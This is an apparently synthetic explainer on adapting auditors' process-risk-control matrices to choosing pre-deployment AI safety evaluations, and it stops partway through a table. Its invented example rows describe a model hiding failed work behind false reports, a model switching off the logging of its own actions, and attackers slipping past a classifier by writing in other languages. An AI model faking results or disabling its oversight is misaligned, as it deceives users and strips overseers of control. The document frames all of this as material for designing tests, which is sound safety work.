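# Using a breakdown into processes, risks and controls to decide which AI safety evaluations to run before deployment

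## What a breakdown into processes, risks and controls is

A breakdown into processes, risks and controls is a way of examining an organisation. It developed in the auditing of company accounts. The auditor divides the organisation's work into repeated activities (the processes), lists what could go wrong in each (the risks), and records the measures that should prevent each risk (the controls). The resulting table shows which measures matter most, and the auditor tests those. Developers of advanced AI models face a similar choice. They could run far more safety tests on a new model than they have time for, so they need a way to decide which ones they must run before anyone uses it.

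### The terms, in the case of one payment

A process is a repeated activity with an owner, an input and an output. For example, when a company pays a supplier, an invoice comes in, a clerk enters it into the accounting system, a manager approves it and the bank sends the money. The owner is the head of the payments team, the input is the invoice and the output is the payment.

A risk issue is one specific thing that could go wrong in a process, stated with its cause and its consequence. For example, a clerk who can both register suppliers and enter invoices could invent a supplier, and the company would pay for goods that never existed. That is specific enough for a reader to know where to look, whereas "fraud" is too vague. *AS 2201*, the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board's standard for audits of internal control, similarly suggests that auditors ask themselves "what could go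 wrong?" within each significant account.

A control is a measure that prevents, detects or corrects a risk issue. The manager's approval should prevent the false payment. A monthly comparison of payments with delivery records would detect it after the money had gone, and an arrangement with the bank to recall payments might correct some of the damage. (AI researchers also use "control" for keeping a powerful system in check. The accounting sense is the humbler one.)

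Inherent risk is the risk without any controls. In this example, it is how likely the invented supplier is, and how much it would cost, if nobody approved anything. Residual risk is the risk that remains once the controls are in place. Some remains here because the manager may be colluding with the clerk, or the clerk may split a large invoice into several that each fall below the approval limit.

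A risk and control matrix is the table that holds all this together. Two rows for the payment process might look like this:

| Process | Risk issue | Control | Evidence that the control works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying suppliers | A clerk who can also register suppliers invents one, and the company pays for nothing | A manager matches each large invoice to an order and a delivery note before approving it | An auditor repeats the match for a sample of past payments |
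| Paying suppliers | A supplier sends a reminder, the clerk enters the invoice a second time, and the company pays twice | The accounting system rejects a repeated invoice number | An auditor enters a duplicate in a test copy of the system |

In real matrices, several controls may address the same risk, and one control may address several risks, as the PCAOB points out. An auditor need not test redundant controls unless redundancy is itself the purpose.

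A control can fail in its design or in its operation, and the standard treats the two separately. A control is well designed if it would stop the error or fraud when competent people with the proper authority carry it out as written. If the manager sees only the total of each day's payments, she could follow the rule exactly for years and never catch the invented supplier, so the design is bad. A control operates effectively if people carry it out as designed and have the authority and competence to do so. Suppose the company fixes the design by showing the manager every invoice beside its order and delivery note, but she leaves her password with the clerk when she goes on holiday for three weeks. The design is still good, but the control does not operate effectively while she is away.

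To judge a control's design, an auditor can usually do a walkthrough, which means following a single payment from invoice to bank statement and questioning staff along the way. Testing whether the control works in practice tends to take more work. The PCAOB ranks the available tests from weakest to strongest: asking people, watching them, inspecting documents, and performing the control again oneself. Asking alone is never enough. The greater the risk, the more evidence the auditor needs, although a control can fail occasionally and still count as effective. That tolerance is less suitable for a filter meant to block help with biological weapons than for a control on invoices.

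### Where the method comes from

One early form of the method was control self-assessment, which the oil company Gulf Canada developed in 1987. The company's general auditor, Bruce McCuaig, was dissatisfied with the standard techniques, which worked poorly for estimates of oil and gas reserves, and a consent decree required the company to report on its internal controls. In response, Gulf Canada had the staff of each business unit assess their own controls in meetings, where they voted anonymously so that they could say what they thought.

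The method is appealing because the people who do a job often know best how it goes wrong. Critics object to the scoring. Assessors generally multiply likelihood by impact, each on a scale of 1 to 5, so an improbable catastrophe (1 × 5) gets the same score as a frequent nuisance (5 × 1). Applying the method to AI raises the same problem, since the worst harms people fear from AI are improbable and catastrophic.

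The common vocabulary came from the framework that COSO, the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission, developed in the early 1990s. COSO is a joint body of five associations of accountants, finance executives and auditors. According to PCAOB's *A Layperson's Guide to Internal Control Over Financial Reporting (ICFR)*, the framework sorts controls by whether they affect a company's operations, its compliance with the law or its financial reporting, and divides internal control into five connected components. In the current version, from 2013, these are the control environment, risk assessment, control activities, information and communication, and monitoring. A risk and control matrix mostly records risk assessment and control activities. The other three components cover whether the organisation's leaders take controls seriously, whether people hear about problems,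 and whether somebody notices when a control becomes less effective.

Congress gave the method legal force in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Section 404 of the Act (*15 USC 7262*) requires each public company's annual report to include an internal control report. In it, management must accept responsibility for the controls over financial reporting and assess how effective they were at the end of the year. The company's outside auditor had to attest to that assessment, and critics called the provision too burdensome for small and medium-sized companies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002*. Auditors now work from the top down and do not test controls whose failure could not plausibly cause a material error in the accounts.

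The method has long been used outside accounting. *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), which the US Government Accountability Office sets for federal agencies, covers operations and compliance as well as reporting, and this revision adds material on fraud and information security.

The last piece is risk-based internal audit. An internal audit function checks a firm's own governance and controls and reports to its board. It can audit every department in rotation. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes a risk-based version, in which auditors weigh the inherent risk and the strength of the controls, then focus on the areas where residual risk is highest. Auditors can then use the matrix to choose tests as well as to record them.

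### Four kinds of test

An accountant uses the matrix to choose tests of controls. An AI developer can also choose from three other kinds of test, all of which involve the model.

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do when testers try to get its best performance. They might give it hacking tools, a network of deliberately vulnerable computers and many attempts, then count the machines it breaks into. The firm Irregular, for example, assesses the offensive cyber capabilities of new models.

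In a propensity evaluation, testers look at what the model tends to do when they don't push it and it is free to choose. For example, they might give it a programming task that it cannot complete honestly and see whether it reports the failure or fakes the result. Propensity and capability don't always match. A model that can write a convincing false report may almost never do so, while a model that is poor at hacking may still attempt it at every opportunity.

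A safeguard evaluation tests whether a protective measure around a model works under realistic attack. One common measure is a classifier, a separate program that screens requests or answers and blocks the dangerous ones. Evaluators act as determined attackers and try to get harmful material past it. Gomez and colleagues note that classifiers have measurable miss rates, and that assurance about them degrades as attackers find new techniques.

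In the fourth kind, the control test, an auditor checks whether a control is well designed and whether people carried it out. This can be done without running a model. For example, the auditor could check the files on the last ten model releases to see whether the responsible executive signed off on each one before release.

Developers need the last two together. Suppose a classifier stops every attack that the evaluators try, but an engineer has switched it off for one large customer because it kept blocking that customer's legitimate requests. The safeguard evaluation will find no problem. Only someone who compares the live system's settings with the company's policy will find the exception. As in the example of the manager's holiday, the control is well designed but isn't being operated.

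### Which deployment "before deployment" refers to

Deployment often begins before public release, when a developer's own staff use a model to write code or run experiments. This internal deployment carries its own risks, and Gomez and colleagues list misuse by insiders, theft of the model and harmful actions by autonomous systems. They also find that outside assurance largely does not cover this period. Even in their illustrative risk register, internal misuse of an unreleased model is rated 8, compared with 15 for a state's theft of the model's weights (the numbers learned in training that make up the model), and the column for the date of the last assessment is blank.

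A developer has at least two deadlines for testing a model. Tests of whether the model might tamper with the code it works on are due before staff connect it to the company's systems. The developer can wait until the public release to test whether outsiders could extract instructions for a weapon, provided that no outsider gets access earlier. The first deadline is harder to meet because internal versions change quickly, and Gomez and colleagues concede that a full audit of each may be infeasible.

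### How the method reached AI developers

Researchers had applied individual risk assessment techniques to AI for some years before Koessler and Schuett (2023) reviewed the available ones in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*. The paper is written for companies that aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that performs as well as or better than people on a wide variety of cognitive tasks. Koessler and Schuett compiled more than a hundred techniques from IEC 31010, an international standard on risk assessment, and from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories. They excluded techniques that consider only business losses, neglect rare disasters, or deal with the reliability of hardware or of people at routine tasks, and then narrowed the rest to ten by priority. The paper cites a survey of 51 experts in which 98% agreed that AGI companies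 should assess risks before deployment, and 94% agreed that they should do so before training starts.

Two of the ten come close to a breakdown by process. Bow tie analysis is a diagram of a risk's causes and consequences, together with the controls that should prevent it or limit the damage. The fishbone method works backwards from a mishap by repeatedly asking "why?" Its inventors meant it for product quality, where the branches of the diagram are the successive steps of making the product. Koessler and Schuett suggest that AI developers could instead use the steps of training, or of a model's whole life cycle, as the branches. They also warn that anyone who forgets a category will miss the causes that belong to it.

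One of their exclusions is now out of date. They left out techniques for human reliability because no routine task at an AGI company seemed able to lead to catastrophe if someone did it badly. They added that this could change once employees had to oversee dangerous systems. Monitoring how people use a model and controlling access to unreleased models look very much like such tasks, and Gomez and colleagues list both as things to audit.

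Koessler and Schuett acknowledged that their ten techniques would not suffice and that companies should also evaluate models for dangerous capabilities and propensities. They left those evaluations out of their review because researchers had devised them specifically for AI. They proposed using the fishbone method to think through what might go wrong during an evaluation, but none of the ten techniques is meant for deciding which evaluations a company should run.

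In 2024 Schuett argued that frontier AI developers need an internal audit function, and Gomez and colleagues then worked out what one might look like. They use one risk as an example, that outsiders use a model's hacking ability for a catastrophic cyberattack. They trace the paths by which this could happen and mark the points where a control should act. They identify five candidates for audit: the evaluation of cyber capabilities, the safety classifier, monitoring after release, incident response, and the decision to release. Although they don't call it one, this is a breakdown into risks and controls, and it includes tests of both the model and the organisation. But the auditors in this scheme check whether the cyber evaluation is accurate, and the need for that evaluation was already obvious from the risk chosen. The need for an evaluation would be less obvious with a risk issue such as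 "staff approve code from the model without reading it".

By then the large developers had published frontier safety frameworks, policies that tie capability levels to required protections. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades them on criteria from risk management. Microsoft's framework scores 50% for its internal audit function and zero for a central risk function. It mentions independent internal audit, but the graders could not tell whether the auditors would check that the controls on frontier AI risks work or only that staff had followed the procedure.

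COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (February 2026) applies the five components and their 17 principles to organisations that use generative AI, for example to match invoices to purchase orders. It has little for the companies that build it. COSO sorts uses of AI into eight "capability types", such as data extraction or forecasting, because products and vendors change too fast to serve as headings. These types cut across industries and processes. "Capability" here means a kind of use, not the upper limit of what a model can do. COSO also warns that the outputs of such systems are probabilistic, so the definition of a control failure may have to change.

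An auditor has a fair idea of what a clerk with too many permissions could do, so the auditor can judge the inherent risk and use testing to check the controls. With a new model, nobody knows how large the inherent risk is until someone has run a capability evaluation. Any method borrowed from auditing has to deal with this difference. Auditors use an accounting matrix to identify which controls to test. Can developers also use one to identify which model evaluations they must run before their staff start using the model, and which before the public does?

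## Listing the processes, risk issues and controls

To fill in a matrix for choosing evaluations, a developer first decides how to divide up its work. This choice matters because people mostly look for risks in the places they have listed. The developer can divide the work by the stages of a model's life, by department, or by the path from a model to a particular harm.

### Three ways to divide a developer

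Engineers will probably find the life-cycle stages (collecting data, then training, testing and releasing the model) most natural. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* uses stages like these to organise security controls. Under the "develop" phase, it covers pretraining, fine-tuning and evaluation, and matches each control with the threats it should reduce. For example, staff should watch the training loss (a measure of the model's errors during training) for anomalies, which may mean someone has tampered with the data. RAND's tables have no columns for owners or evidence, so a developer would have to add them.

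Lists of stages tend to leave out internal deployment and ongoing work such as guarding the weights, handling incidents and managing contractors. RAND's account of development ends with a trained model that "will be released to the public" and doesn't mention the weeks when only staff have it. Gomez and colleagues warn about internal use, but they sort their examples of audit evidence into five phases that don't include it (governance, data, model development, pre-deployment evaluation and post-deployment monitoring).

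If the developer lists processes by department instead, every row has an obvious owner. But even if each department's list is complete, the lists can miss mistakes in work that passes between departments. For example, the research team might retrain a model a week before launch and assume that the product team will tell the evaluators, while the product team assumes the research team will. Departments also change quickly at AI companies. Gomez and colleagues mention that Anthropic doubled its workforce to 1,300 by 2025, and that new teams can stray far from established processes and reporting lines.

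The third approach is to start from a harm and trace the steps that lead to it, as Gomez and colleagues did with the catastrophic cyberattack. This is the most direct way to find evaluations, because the first step is usually something the model would have to be able to do. But it only covers harms that somebody has thought of. It also makes mundane failures easy to miss, because a contractor's account that nobody closes could contribute to many harms, yet few people would think of it when imagining a catastrophe.

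Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, had a similar problem when they sorted several hundred proposed safety measures. They tried five arrangements: by stage of risk management, by life cycle, by actor, by risk, and by whether the measure acts on the technology or on people. A mixture of life cycle and the technical/human split fitted the most measures. A mixture seems sensible for a developer too. The developer can start with the life-cycle stages, add ongoing activities, name one owner for each process, and then trace a few paths to harm to see whether they involve any process missing from the list.

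Gomez and colleagues also suggest sorting controls into three layers, according to whether they act on the model, on the systems around it or on the company's decisions. Each layer leaves some problems uncovered. A model that reliably refuses dangerous requests is no protection against a thief who copies its weights. Good monitoring doesn't measure how dangerous the model was to begin with. A well-run committee may be overseeing controls that don't work. The credit agency Equifax had risk registers and incident-handling policies before its 2017 data breach, but it left a known vulnerability unpatched. If all the controls on a serious risk issue sit in one layer, the owner should take another look at the issue.

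### An invented developer with twelve processes

An invented developer trains its own models, sells access to them and uses them for its own research. Its staff have divided the work into 12 processes and found 58 risk issues. Everything in this table is also invented, including the counts.

| Process | Input | Output | Owner | Risk issues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data acquisition | Web pages, licensed books, purchased datasets | A filtered training set | Head of data | 4 |
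| Pretraining | The training set | A base model that continues text | Head of pretraining | 3 |
| Post-training | The base model, example answers, ratings | A model that follows instructions | Head of post-training | 6 |
| Capability evaluation | A version of the model | A report on what it can do | Head of evaluations | 5 |
| Building safeguards | Evaluation reports, examples of misuse | Classifiers and other protections | Head of safeguards | 5 |
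| Storage of model weights | Weight files | Copies for approved uses | Head of security | 5 |
| Internal deployment | A new model, requests from staff | Code, data and experiments | Head of research engineering | 8 |
| Release decision | Reports on the model and its safeguards | A signed decision to release, restrict or delay | Chief risk officer | 4 |
| Serving and access | Customers' applications and requests | Accounts and answers | Head of product | 6 |
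| Monitoring | Records of use | Alerts | Head of trust and safety | 5 |
| Incident response | Alerts, reports from outsiders | Shutdowns, repairs, notices | Head of incident response | 4 |
| Management of contractors | Contracts, requests for access | Finished work, accounts opened and closed | Head of procurement | 3 |

Capability evaluation is one of the processes because people can do it badly, for instance by stopping before they have found the best the model can do. Evaluations also supply evidence for the other rows. It is less clear that an evaluation is a control, because a test result makes nobody safer until someone acts on it. In the invented developer's matrix, the control is therefore the rule that nobody may release a model above a certain score until a safeguard is in place, and the company uses the evaluation to find out whether the rule applies. Many published lists do count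 evaluations as controls. Ready Research's *AI Risk Mitigation Taxonomy*, an online draft of the list that Saeri and colleagues compiled, gives "dangerous capability evaluations" as an example of a mitigation.

### How finely to divide the work

The totals of 12 processes and 58 risk issues have no special significance. A process is probably too large if two people would each claim to run it. The invented developer could have split post-training into writing examples, collecting ratings and running the training, but its staff kept it as one process because one person is responsible for all three steps and the steps produce a single model. They listed weight storage separately from serving and access because different people do the work and an auditor would look at different records.

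How broadly a risk issue is defined matters for choosing evaluations. *The Unified Control Framework* (Eisenberg, Gamboa and Sherman, 2025) lists risks and controls for companies that want to govern their use of AI. One of its 50 risk scenarios, "AI possessing dangerous capabilities", covers deception, weapons, persuasion, political strategy, hacking, AI development, situational awareness (roughly, a model's knowledge of its own circumstances) and self-proliferation. A bank that buys a chatbot may need no more detail, but a developer cannot choose a test from this scenario, because a test of hacking would reveal almost nothing about biological weapons.

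Risk issues can also be too narrow. A separate row for every hacking technique would add hundreds of rows to the matrix, most with the same control and the same test. A reasonable rule is to split a risk issue if its parts need different evidence, and to merge two risk issues if the same evidence is enough to assess both.

This rule gives different results from the one that Eisenberg and colleagues followed. They wrote at least one control for each risk, more than 100 in total, then merged overlapping controls until they had 41. In their final list, toxic remarks, sexually abusive material and instructions for violence all have the same controls, though the implementation details differ. A company choosing a content filter can group the three this way, but it would be a mistake for a company choosing evaluations to treat them as one risk, because a filter could catch every racist remark and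 still miss instructions for a bomb.

### Where the company ends

Much of a developer's work happens outside the company. Contractors write example answers, outside firms test models, and cloud providers run the data centres. If a mistake by one of these suppliers could harm users or expose the model, the risk issue belongs in the matrix, with one of the developer's own employees as its owner. Supplier processes without such risks, such as payroll, can be left out. The owner may not be able to run the control, but can still check on it. For example, the head of security doesn't guard the cloud provider's building, but she can ask for the results of the provider's last security test and record the answer, or the lack of one.

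Published lists help somewhat with this. *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026) describes a list from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, that marks who owns each control and gives separate guidance for five roles, including model providers, cloud providers and customers. Eisenberg and colleagues describe three third-party scenarios: suppliers who disclose too little, dependence on suppliers, and being unable to switch suppliers. These are a buyer's concerns, and none of them would lead a developer to think of a tester who still has access to an unreleased model after the contract ends.

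Internal deployment is harder to define, because researchers disagree about what the term covers. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) cites earlier work that reserved the term for systems available only within the developer. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) counts unreleased models, and also released ones that staff run with extra capabilities, wider access or weaker filters. The disclosure paper itself counts any model that does "privileged" work, such as AI research, generating training data, running evaluations or maintaining core infrastructure, even if the public can use the same model.

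These definitions can give opposite answers. If engineers use the public version of a model, with its normal filters and access, to write training code, only the definition by task includes that use. If the marketing department drafts slogans with an unreleased model, all the definitions except the one by task include it. The invented developer lists both uses, because a flaw in the training code could end up in the next model, and someone in marketing could leak or misuse the unreleased one.

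Staff may also be tempted to leave a system out because it is only an experiment. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes the same problem in the law, where working internal systems can escape obligations because the line between exempt "research" and regulated "deployment" is blurred. The invented developer counts its internal deployment process as starting when anyone outside the evaluation team first gives a model a real task or access to a real system, even if staff call the work an experiment.

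### Six rows in full

To fill in a row, the process owner meets a few of the people who do the work and asks what could go wrong. The first answer is usually too short. When the head of research engineering at the invented developer asked about internal deployment, an engineer said the model might write bad code. She asked why anyone would accept it, and he said there was too much code to read. She asked what would happen then, and a colleague from security said the model could switch off the logging of its own actions without anyone noticing. They then had a cause, an event and a consequence. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) similarly describes risk identification as finding the sources of risk, the events that might follow, the existing controls and the consequences.

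Here are the finished row and five others, all six invented. The last column gives the evidence that would show whether the control works. The company may or may not have that evidence.

| Process | Risk issue | Control | Owner | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data acquisition | The filter for papers on dangerous viruses cannot read scanned pages, so the model learns from them and could help someone make a pathogen | Software turns scans into text before the filter runs | Head of data | Staff plant marked papers, some of them scanned, and count how many get through. Virologists test what the trained model knows |
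| Post-training | Raters reward reports that look complete, so the model learns to hide failed work, and users rely on false results | Each week engineers redo a sample of highly rated tasks and remove those with false reports | Head of post-training | An auditor inspects the weekly records. Testers give the model impossible tasks and count the false reports |
| Building safeguards | Engineers train the classifier mostly on English, so an attacker who writes in another language gets instructions for a weapon | Software translates every answer into English before the classifier screens it | Head of safeguards | Skilled attackers try to get past the classifier in 20 languages |
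| Internal deployment | The model writes more code than staff can read, so they approve a change that stops the logging of its actions, and nobody sees what it does next | The code system accepts changes to logging and security only after two people approve them | Head of research engineering | An auditor searches for changes without two approvals. Testers plant flawed changes and count how many the reviewers catch |
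| Release decision | Engineers retrain the model after testing, so the company releases a version whose hacking skills nobody has measured | Release software refuses any model file that differs from the tested one | Chief risk officer | An auditor compares the files for the last ten releases and tries to release an altered file on a test system |
| Management of contractors | An outside tester's account stays open after the contract ends, and a thief uses it to reach an unreleased model | Accounts close automatically on the last day of the contract | Head of procurement | An auditor compares the open accounts with the current contracts |

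The evidence for the code reviews has two parts because the auditor can check whether two people approved each change, but only the planted flaws would show whether they approved it without reading it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* uses the term "key control indicator" for a measurable signal of how well a mitigation works. Here it would be the share of planted flaws that the reviewers catch. If they catch 19 out of 20 in March and 11 out of 20 in June (both figures are invented), the owner knows that something has changed, even though every file still has two approvals.

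The control on the release decision is similar to a check that Gomez and colleagues suggest, in which auditors use cryptography to verify that the company put into service the same version it evaluated for safety. This catches accidental mismatches as well as deception and is fairly cheap, but it can't show whether the evaluation was good.

### Three common mistakes

People often write a risk as a missing control, such as "We do not monitor internal use." The only possible response to that is to start monitoring, so the company buys some software, marks the risk as handled and never decides what the software should look for. A corrected version would be "An employee uses an unreleased model to find flaws in a customer's software and sells them to criminals." The risk's owner can now weigh monitoring against other controls, such as restricting who may give the model hacking tools, and a tester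 knows what behaviour to imitate.

*Writing Good Risk Statements*, published by ISACA, an association of IT auditors, explains the underlying confusion between causes and events. In its example, encryption that doesn't work is a cause and a leak of customers' data is the event, because only the leak directly affects what the company is trying to protect. Paladin Risk, a consultancy, writes in *Risk Tip # 8* that it regularly sees "ineffective testing of IT system" entered as a risk, and it classes such entries as causes or consequences. Even the careful list by Eisenberg and colleagues includes a scenario called "Inadequate observability", which means that the AI system may lack sufficient logging. A developer that copied this entry would still have to work out what might happen unobserved.

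Another mistake is to list a control that nobody can test, such as "Staff use internal models responsibly." The owner would probably learn only after the damage that this control had failed. A better version is "Internal models can reach the training servers only through a gateway that records every command and refuses deletions." A tester can check that in ten minutes by trying to delete a file.

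Some important things are harder to list. Saeri and colleagues could not fit "safety culture" into their categories because it describes a condition of the company and does not easily become a particular action. They still think such conditions may explain why some companies carry out safety measures well and others badly, so the developer should keep the row. It could look for evidence that an outsider can verify. Gomez and colleagues propose that auditors search the records for times when the safety framework stopped a deployment or materially changed a decision. A company with many releases and no such case might have been lucky, but the auditor would want an explanation.

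The last mistake is to count one control several times. Suppose a classifier misses 10% of attacks. If the developer adds a second classifier that also misses 10%, independently of the first, only 1% of attacks get past both (0.1 × 0.1). But if the matrix lists the same classifier twice, as "output screening" and as "misuse prevention", 10% of attacks still get through. Real filters rarely fail independently, so even two separate classifiers would usually let through more than 1%.

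The same control can also appear in several rows. In the Unified Control Framework, each control addresses an average of 4.1 risk scenarios, and the programme of adversarial testing and red teaming (in which testers play the attacker) addresses eight. This reuse is efficient, and Eisenberg and colleagues intended it. But 41 controls with an average of 4.1 links each make about 168 links, or more than three for each of the 50 scenarios. Someone who counted only the links could conclude that every risk had several layers of protection, without noticing how many of those layers relied on the same team.

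To correct this, the invented developer lists each control once in a separate table, with a number, its owner and the date of its last test. The risk issue rows refer to the control by its number. The red team, which used to appear beside eight risk issues as if it were eight teams, is now one control, and each of the eight rows has a place for its own result. If the team spent all of June on cyberattacks, only the rows on cyberattacks have a result for June. If the team loses half its members, the owner can see which eight rows may be affected.

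### What ready-made lists offer

A developer can start from an existing list. Saeri and colleagues at MIT compiled the broadest list of controls. They took 831 mitigations from 13 documents published between 2023 and 2025 and sorted them into four categories (governance and oversight, technical and security, operational process, transparency and accountability) with 23 subcategories. All but 16 of the mitigations fitted. The researchers extracted the mitigations by hand because the AI assistants they had hoped to use sometimes left out mitigations, merged several into one or invented new ones.

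Saeri and colleagues chose the documents by judgement, from work they knew and the sources it cited, and did not search systematically. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) supplied 203 of the mitigations and a British government department another 170, so two documents account for 45% of the list. The list is also uneven by subject, with 127 mitigations under testing and auditing and nine under model alignment, the technical work of making a model follow human values and intentions. They warn that frequency does not measure importance. In an earlier version, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025), they say they aimed for breadth at some cost to the coherence of the categories.

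The list is useful for someone stuck on the control column. For example, under staged deployment, Ready Research's draft suggests treating each model update as a new deployment, which would suit the row on retraining after tests. The list is much less useful for deciding what a control is for, because only seven of the 13 documents explicitly link their mitigations to risks, and four make no link. Saeri and colleagues also did not assess whether the mitigations work. The list comes entirely from published proposals, and Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What Works?*, added four categories to it after analysing news reports of AI incidents.

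The Unified Control Framework is smaller, and it is closer to a finished matrix because it links risks to controls. Eisenberg and colleagues at Credo AI, which develops AI governance software, drew their 50 scenarios largely from lists by MIT, NIST and IBM. They used the AI model Claude to group similar risks and suggest wording for gaps. For each control, they wrote guidance on who should act and what evidence to keep. For access controls, for instance, the evidence includes configuration files, logs and records of regular reviews. A developer could copy much of this into the owner and evidence columns.

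The checks on the framework were modest. Six employees of an AI governance company reviewed the risks, and a panel of seven reviewed the guidance. Eisenberg and colleagues also compared the controls with Colorado's AI Act and found that they covered 13 of 14 requirements (elsewhere the paper counts 12). The missing requirement was a duty to disclose discrimination by a high-risk system, so they added a general incident response control, bringing the total to 42 controls. This is decent evidence that the framework suits a company that must comply with that law, but weak evidence about catastrophic risks from a new model, which the comparison did not test. Eisenberg and colleagues write that their basic assumption, that a framework of controls can meaningfully reduce AI risk, "warrants scrutiny".

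Agreement between the two lists is less reassuring than it would be if they were independent. The Unified Control Framework is one of the 13 documents in the MIT list, and many of the framework's risks came from an earlier MIT collection.

The Cloud Security Alliance plans a list of controls for the worst cases. Its existing AI Controls Matrix has 247 control objectives in 18 domains, plus a 320-question questionnaire for assessing a company against them. Only 13 of the objectives are in the model security domain. Much of the rest is ordinary security for computers and data centres. According to Bregkou, 110 of the objectives have no counterpart in NIST's AI risk frameworks, largely because NIST leaves infrastructure to other standards. A developer could use the matrix to secure stored model weights, but would find less in it about what the model itself might do.

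An annex on catastrophic risk is meant to fill that gap. The Cloud Security Alliance's April announcement, *The Catastrophic Risk Annex* (2026), says that many existing controls are too abstract to validate. It proposes controls on autonomy, tool use and containment, each with evidence that an independent assessor could examine. Assessors might test these controls by trying to bypass a human approval step, or by checking that a kill switch still works under pressure. But Campus Technology's *Cloud Security Alliance Expands Focus on Governance and Assurance for Agentic AI* (2026) found no specific control text in the plans.

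The announcement scheduled the writing of the controls for June to September 2026, but the project's own page, Cloud Security Alliance's *Catastrophic Risk Annex*, shows it continuing into 2027, with pilot audits that year and completion in December. A developer that needs to test a model before then will have to write most of these rows itself.

It is probably best to write a first draft before opening any of the lists, since people who start from someone else's headings may stop thinking of new items once they have filled those in. The invented developer's staff found 51 risk issues on their own and seven more when they compared their draft with the lists. For example, the MIT subcategory on whistleblowers led them to realise that an employee with doubts about a release could report them only to the manager pushing for it.

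## Deciding which evaluation each risk issue calls for

The evidence column of a matrix can hold anything from a folder of signed forms to a month of attacks on a classifier. The invented developer's staff filled in the six rows above by judgement. With 58 rows to get through, a process owner who wants to finish before lunch may write "red teaming" beside everything, and the evaluation team will be no closer to knowing what it must run. Four questions, asked in order about each risk issue, can narrow the choice:

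1. Does the risk issue depend on what the model can do or tends to do? If not, a control test is enough.
2. If it does, does it call for a capability, propensity or safeguard evaluation?
3. Which result would change the release decision?
4. What threshold counts as that result? The company must set it before the test.

### Does the risk depend on the model?

To decide whether a risk issue calls for testing the model, the process owner can imagine that the company replaces its model with a weak, well-behaved one. If the same thing could still go wrong, and the same control would have to stop it, testing the model won't help. For example, an outside tester's account can stay open after the contract ends regardless of what the model can do, and an auditor can find the open account without running the model.

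The damage a thief could do with that account depends on the model, but the company needs no extra evaluation for this. It can use the scores from the rows on weapons and hacking, and check the accounts more often as those scores rise.

Control tests can uncover serious failures at a company whose model passes every evaluation. Gomez and colleagues suggest checking the board's unredacted minutes for releases that went ahead despite an unresolved safety concern, and searching the training code's history for undocumented changes.

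The opposite mistake is to treat a risk as purely a matter of staff discipline. In the internal deployment row, staff approve the model's code without reading it. Planting flaws in the code tests how carefully they read it, but not whether the model would ever write a change that stops the logging of its own actions. That row also needs a test of the model. Process owners may not know enough about models to notice this, so at the invented developer someone from the evaluation team reviews every "no".

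### Capability, propensity or safeguard?

Asking who wants the harm helps decide which evaluation a row needs. A row needs a capability evaluation if a person wants the harm and needs the model's help to cause it, a propensity evaluation if nobody wants the harm but the model might cause it anyway, and a safeguard evaluation if the company is relying on a filter or a monitor to stop it. Many rows need two of these.

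Capability evaluations should usually come before safeguard evaluations, because if a model can't help anyone make a pathogen, the classifier has nothing dangerous to block. But a low capability score is reassuring only if the testers tried as hard as an attacker would. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) ask for evaluations that estimate the upper bound of what a model can do, using as much effort and computing power as real attackers might.

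They also point out that this shortcut stops working as models improve. Once a model is capable of serious harm, capability evaluations can't show that it is safe, and the developer needs evidence that it won't cause that harm. Campos and colleagues wrote in early 2025 that nobody had demonstrated a method that gives strong guarantees of this kind for large language models. A developer should therefore expect more of its rows to need propensity and safeguard evaluations with each new model.

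The test also has to match the process. Apollo Research, which evaluates models for deception, distinguishes a model's capabilities and propensities from its "available affordances", meaning its resources and opportunities for affecting the world. The same model has few affordances in a chat window and many when it can edit the company's training code. Apollo Research recommends an audit of any proposal to change a model's affordances. If the head of research engineering gives the model access to a new system, she has to review that row of the matrix again, because the test result may be out of date even though the model hasn't changed.

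### The result and the threshold

A test should be required only if some result would change what the company does. Before the test, the invented developer's chief risk officer writes down what she will do if the result is good and what she will do if it is bad. If she would release the model either way, researchers may still find the test interesting, but the release shouldn't wait for it.

The entries might match for two reasons. The company may have decided to switch on the biology classifier whatever the model's biology score, in which case the evaluators can skip measuring the score and spend their time attacking the classifier. Or nobody may be willing to delay the launch over this risk. In that case the test is pointless, but the risk remains, and someone senior should accept it in writing.

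The release decision includes whether to give staff access to the model, and tests for that step are due earlier than tests for public release. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Anthropic made Mythos Preview available internally at least six weeks before announcing it, and the model had advanced capabilities relevant to hacking.

The company should set the threshold before it runs the evaluation, because it may be tempted to move it after seeing the result. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* describes a possible example. A draft of xAI's framework contained specific capability thresholds. xAI's model Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded those thresholds on cyber evaluations. The final framework, published in August, no longer contained them. An outsider can't tell whether xAI removed them because of the result.

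A threshold also needs a test large enough to detect a breach. Suppose the invented developer decides that its model may not edit code if it ever tries to switch off logging. The evaluators propose 1,000 trial tasks. If the model does this once in every 1,000 tasks on average, the chance that they see nothing is 0.999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times, or about 37%. With 3,000 tasks, the chance falls to about 5%, so they settle on 3,000. (The calculation assumes that the tasks are independent and resemble the real work, which is optimistic.)

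Here are the answers for the six example rows. All the thresholds are invented.

| Risk issue | Depends on the model? | Test | Result that would change a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model learns from scanned papers on dangerous viruses | Yes | Capability evaluation by virologists | The model solves more than 30% of their laboratory problems: no public release without a biology classifier |
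| The model learns to hide failed work | Yes | Propensity evaluation with 500 impossible tasks | More than 10 false reports: the model goes back to post-training |
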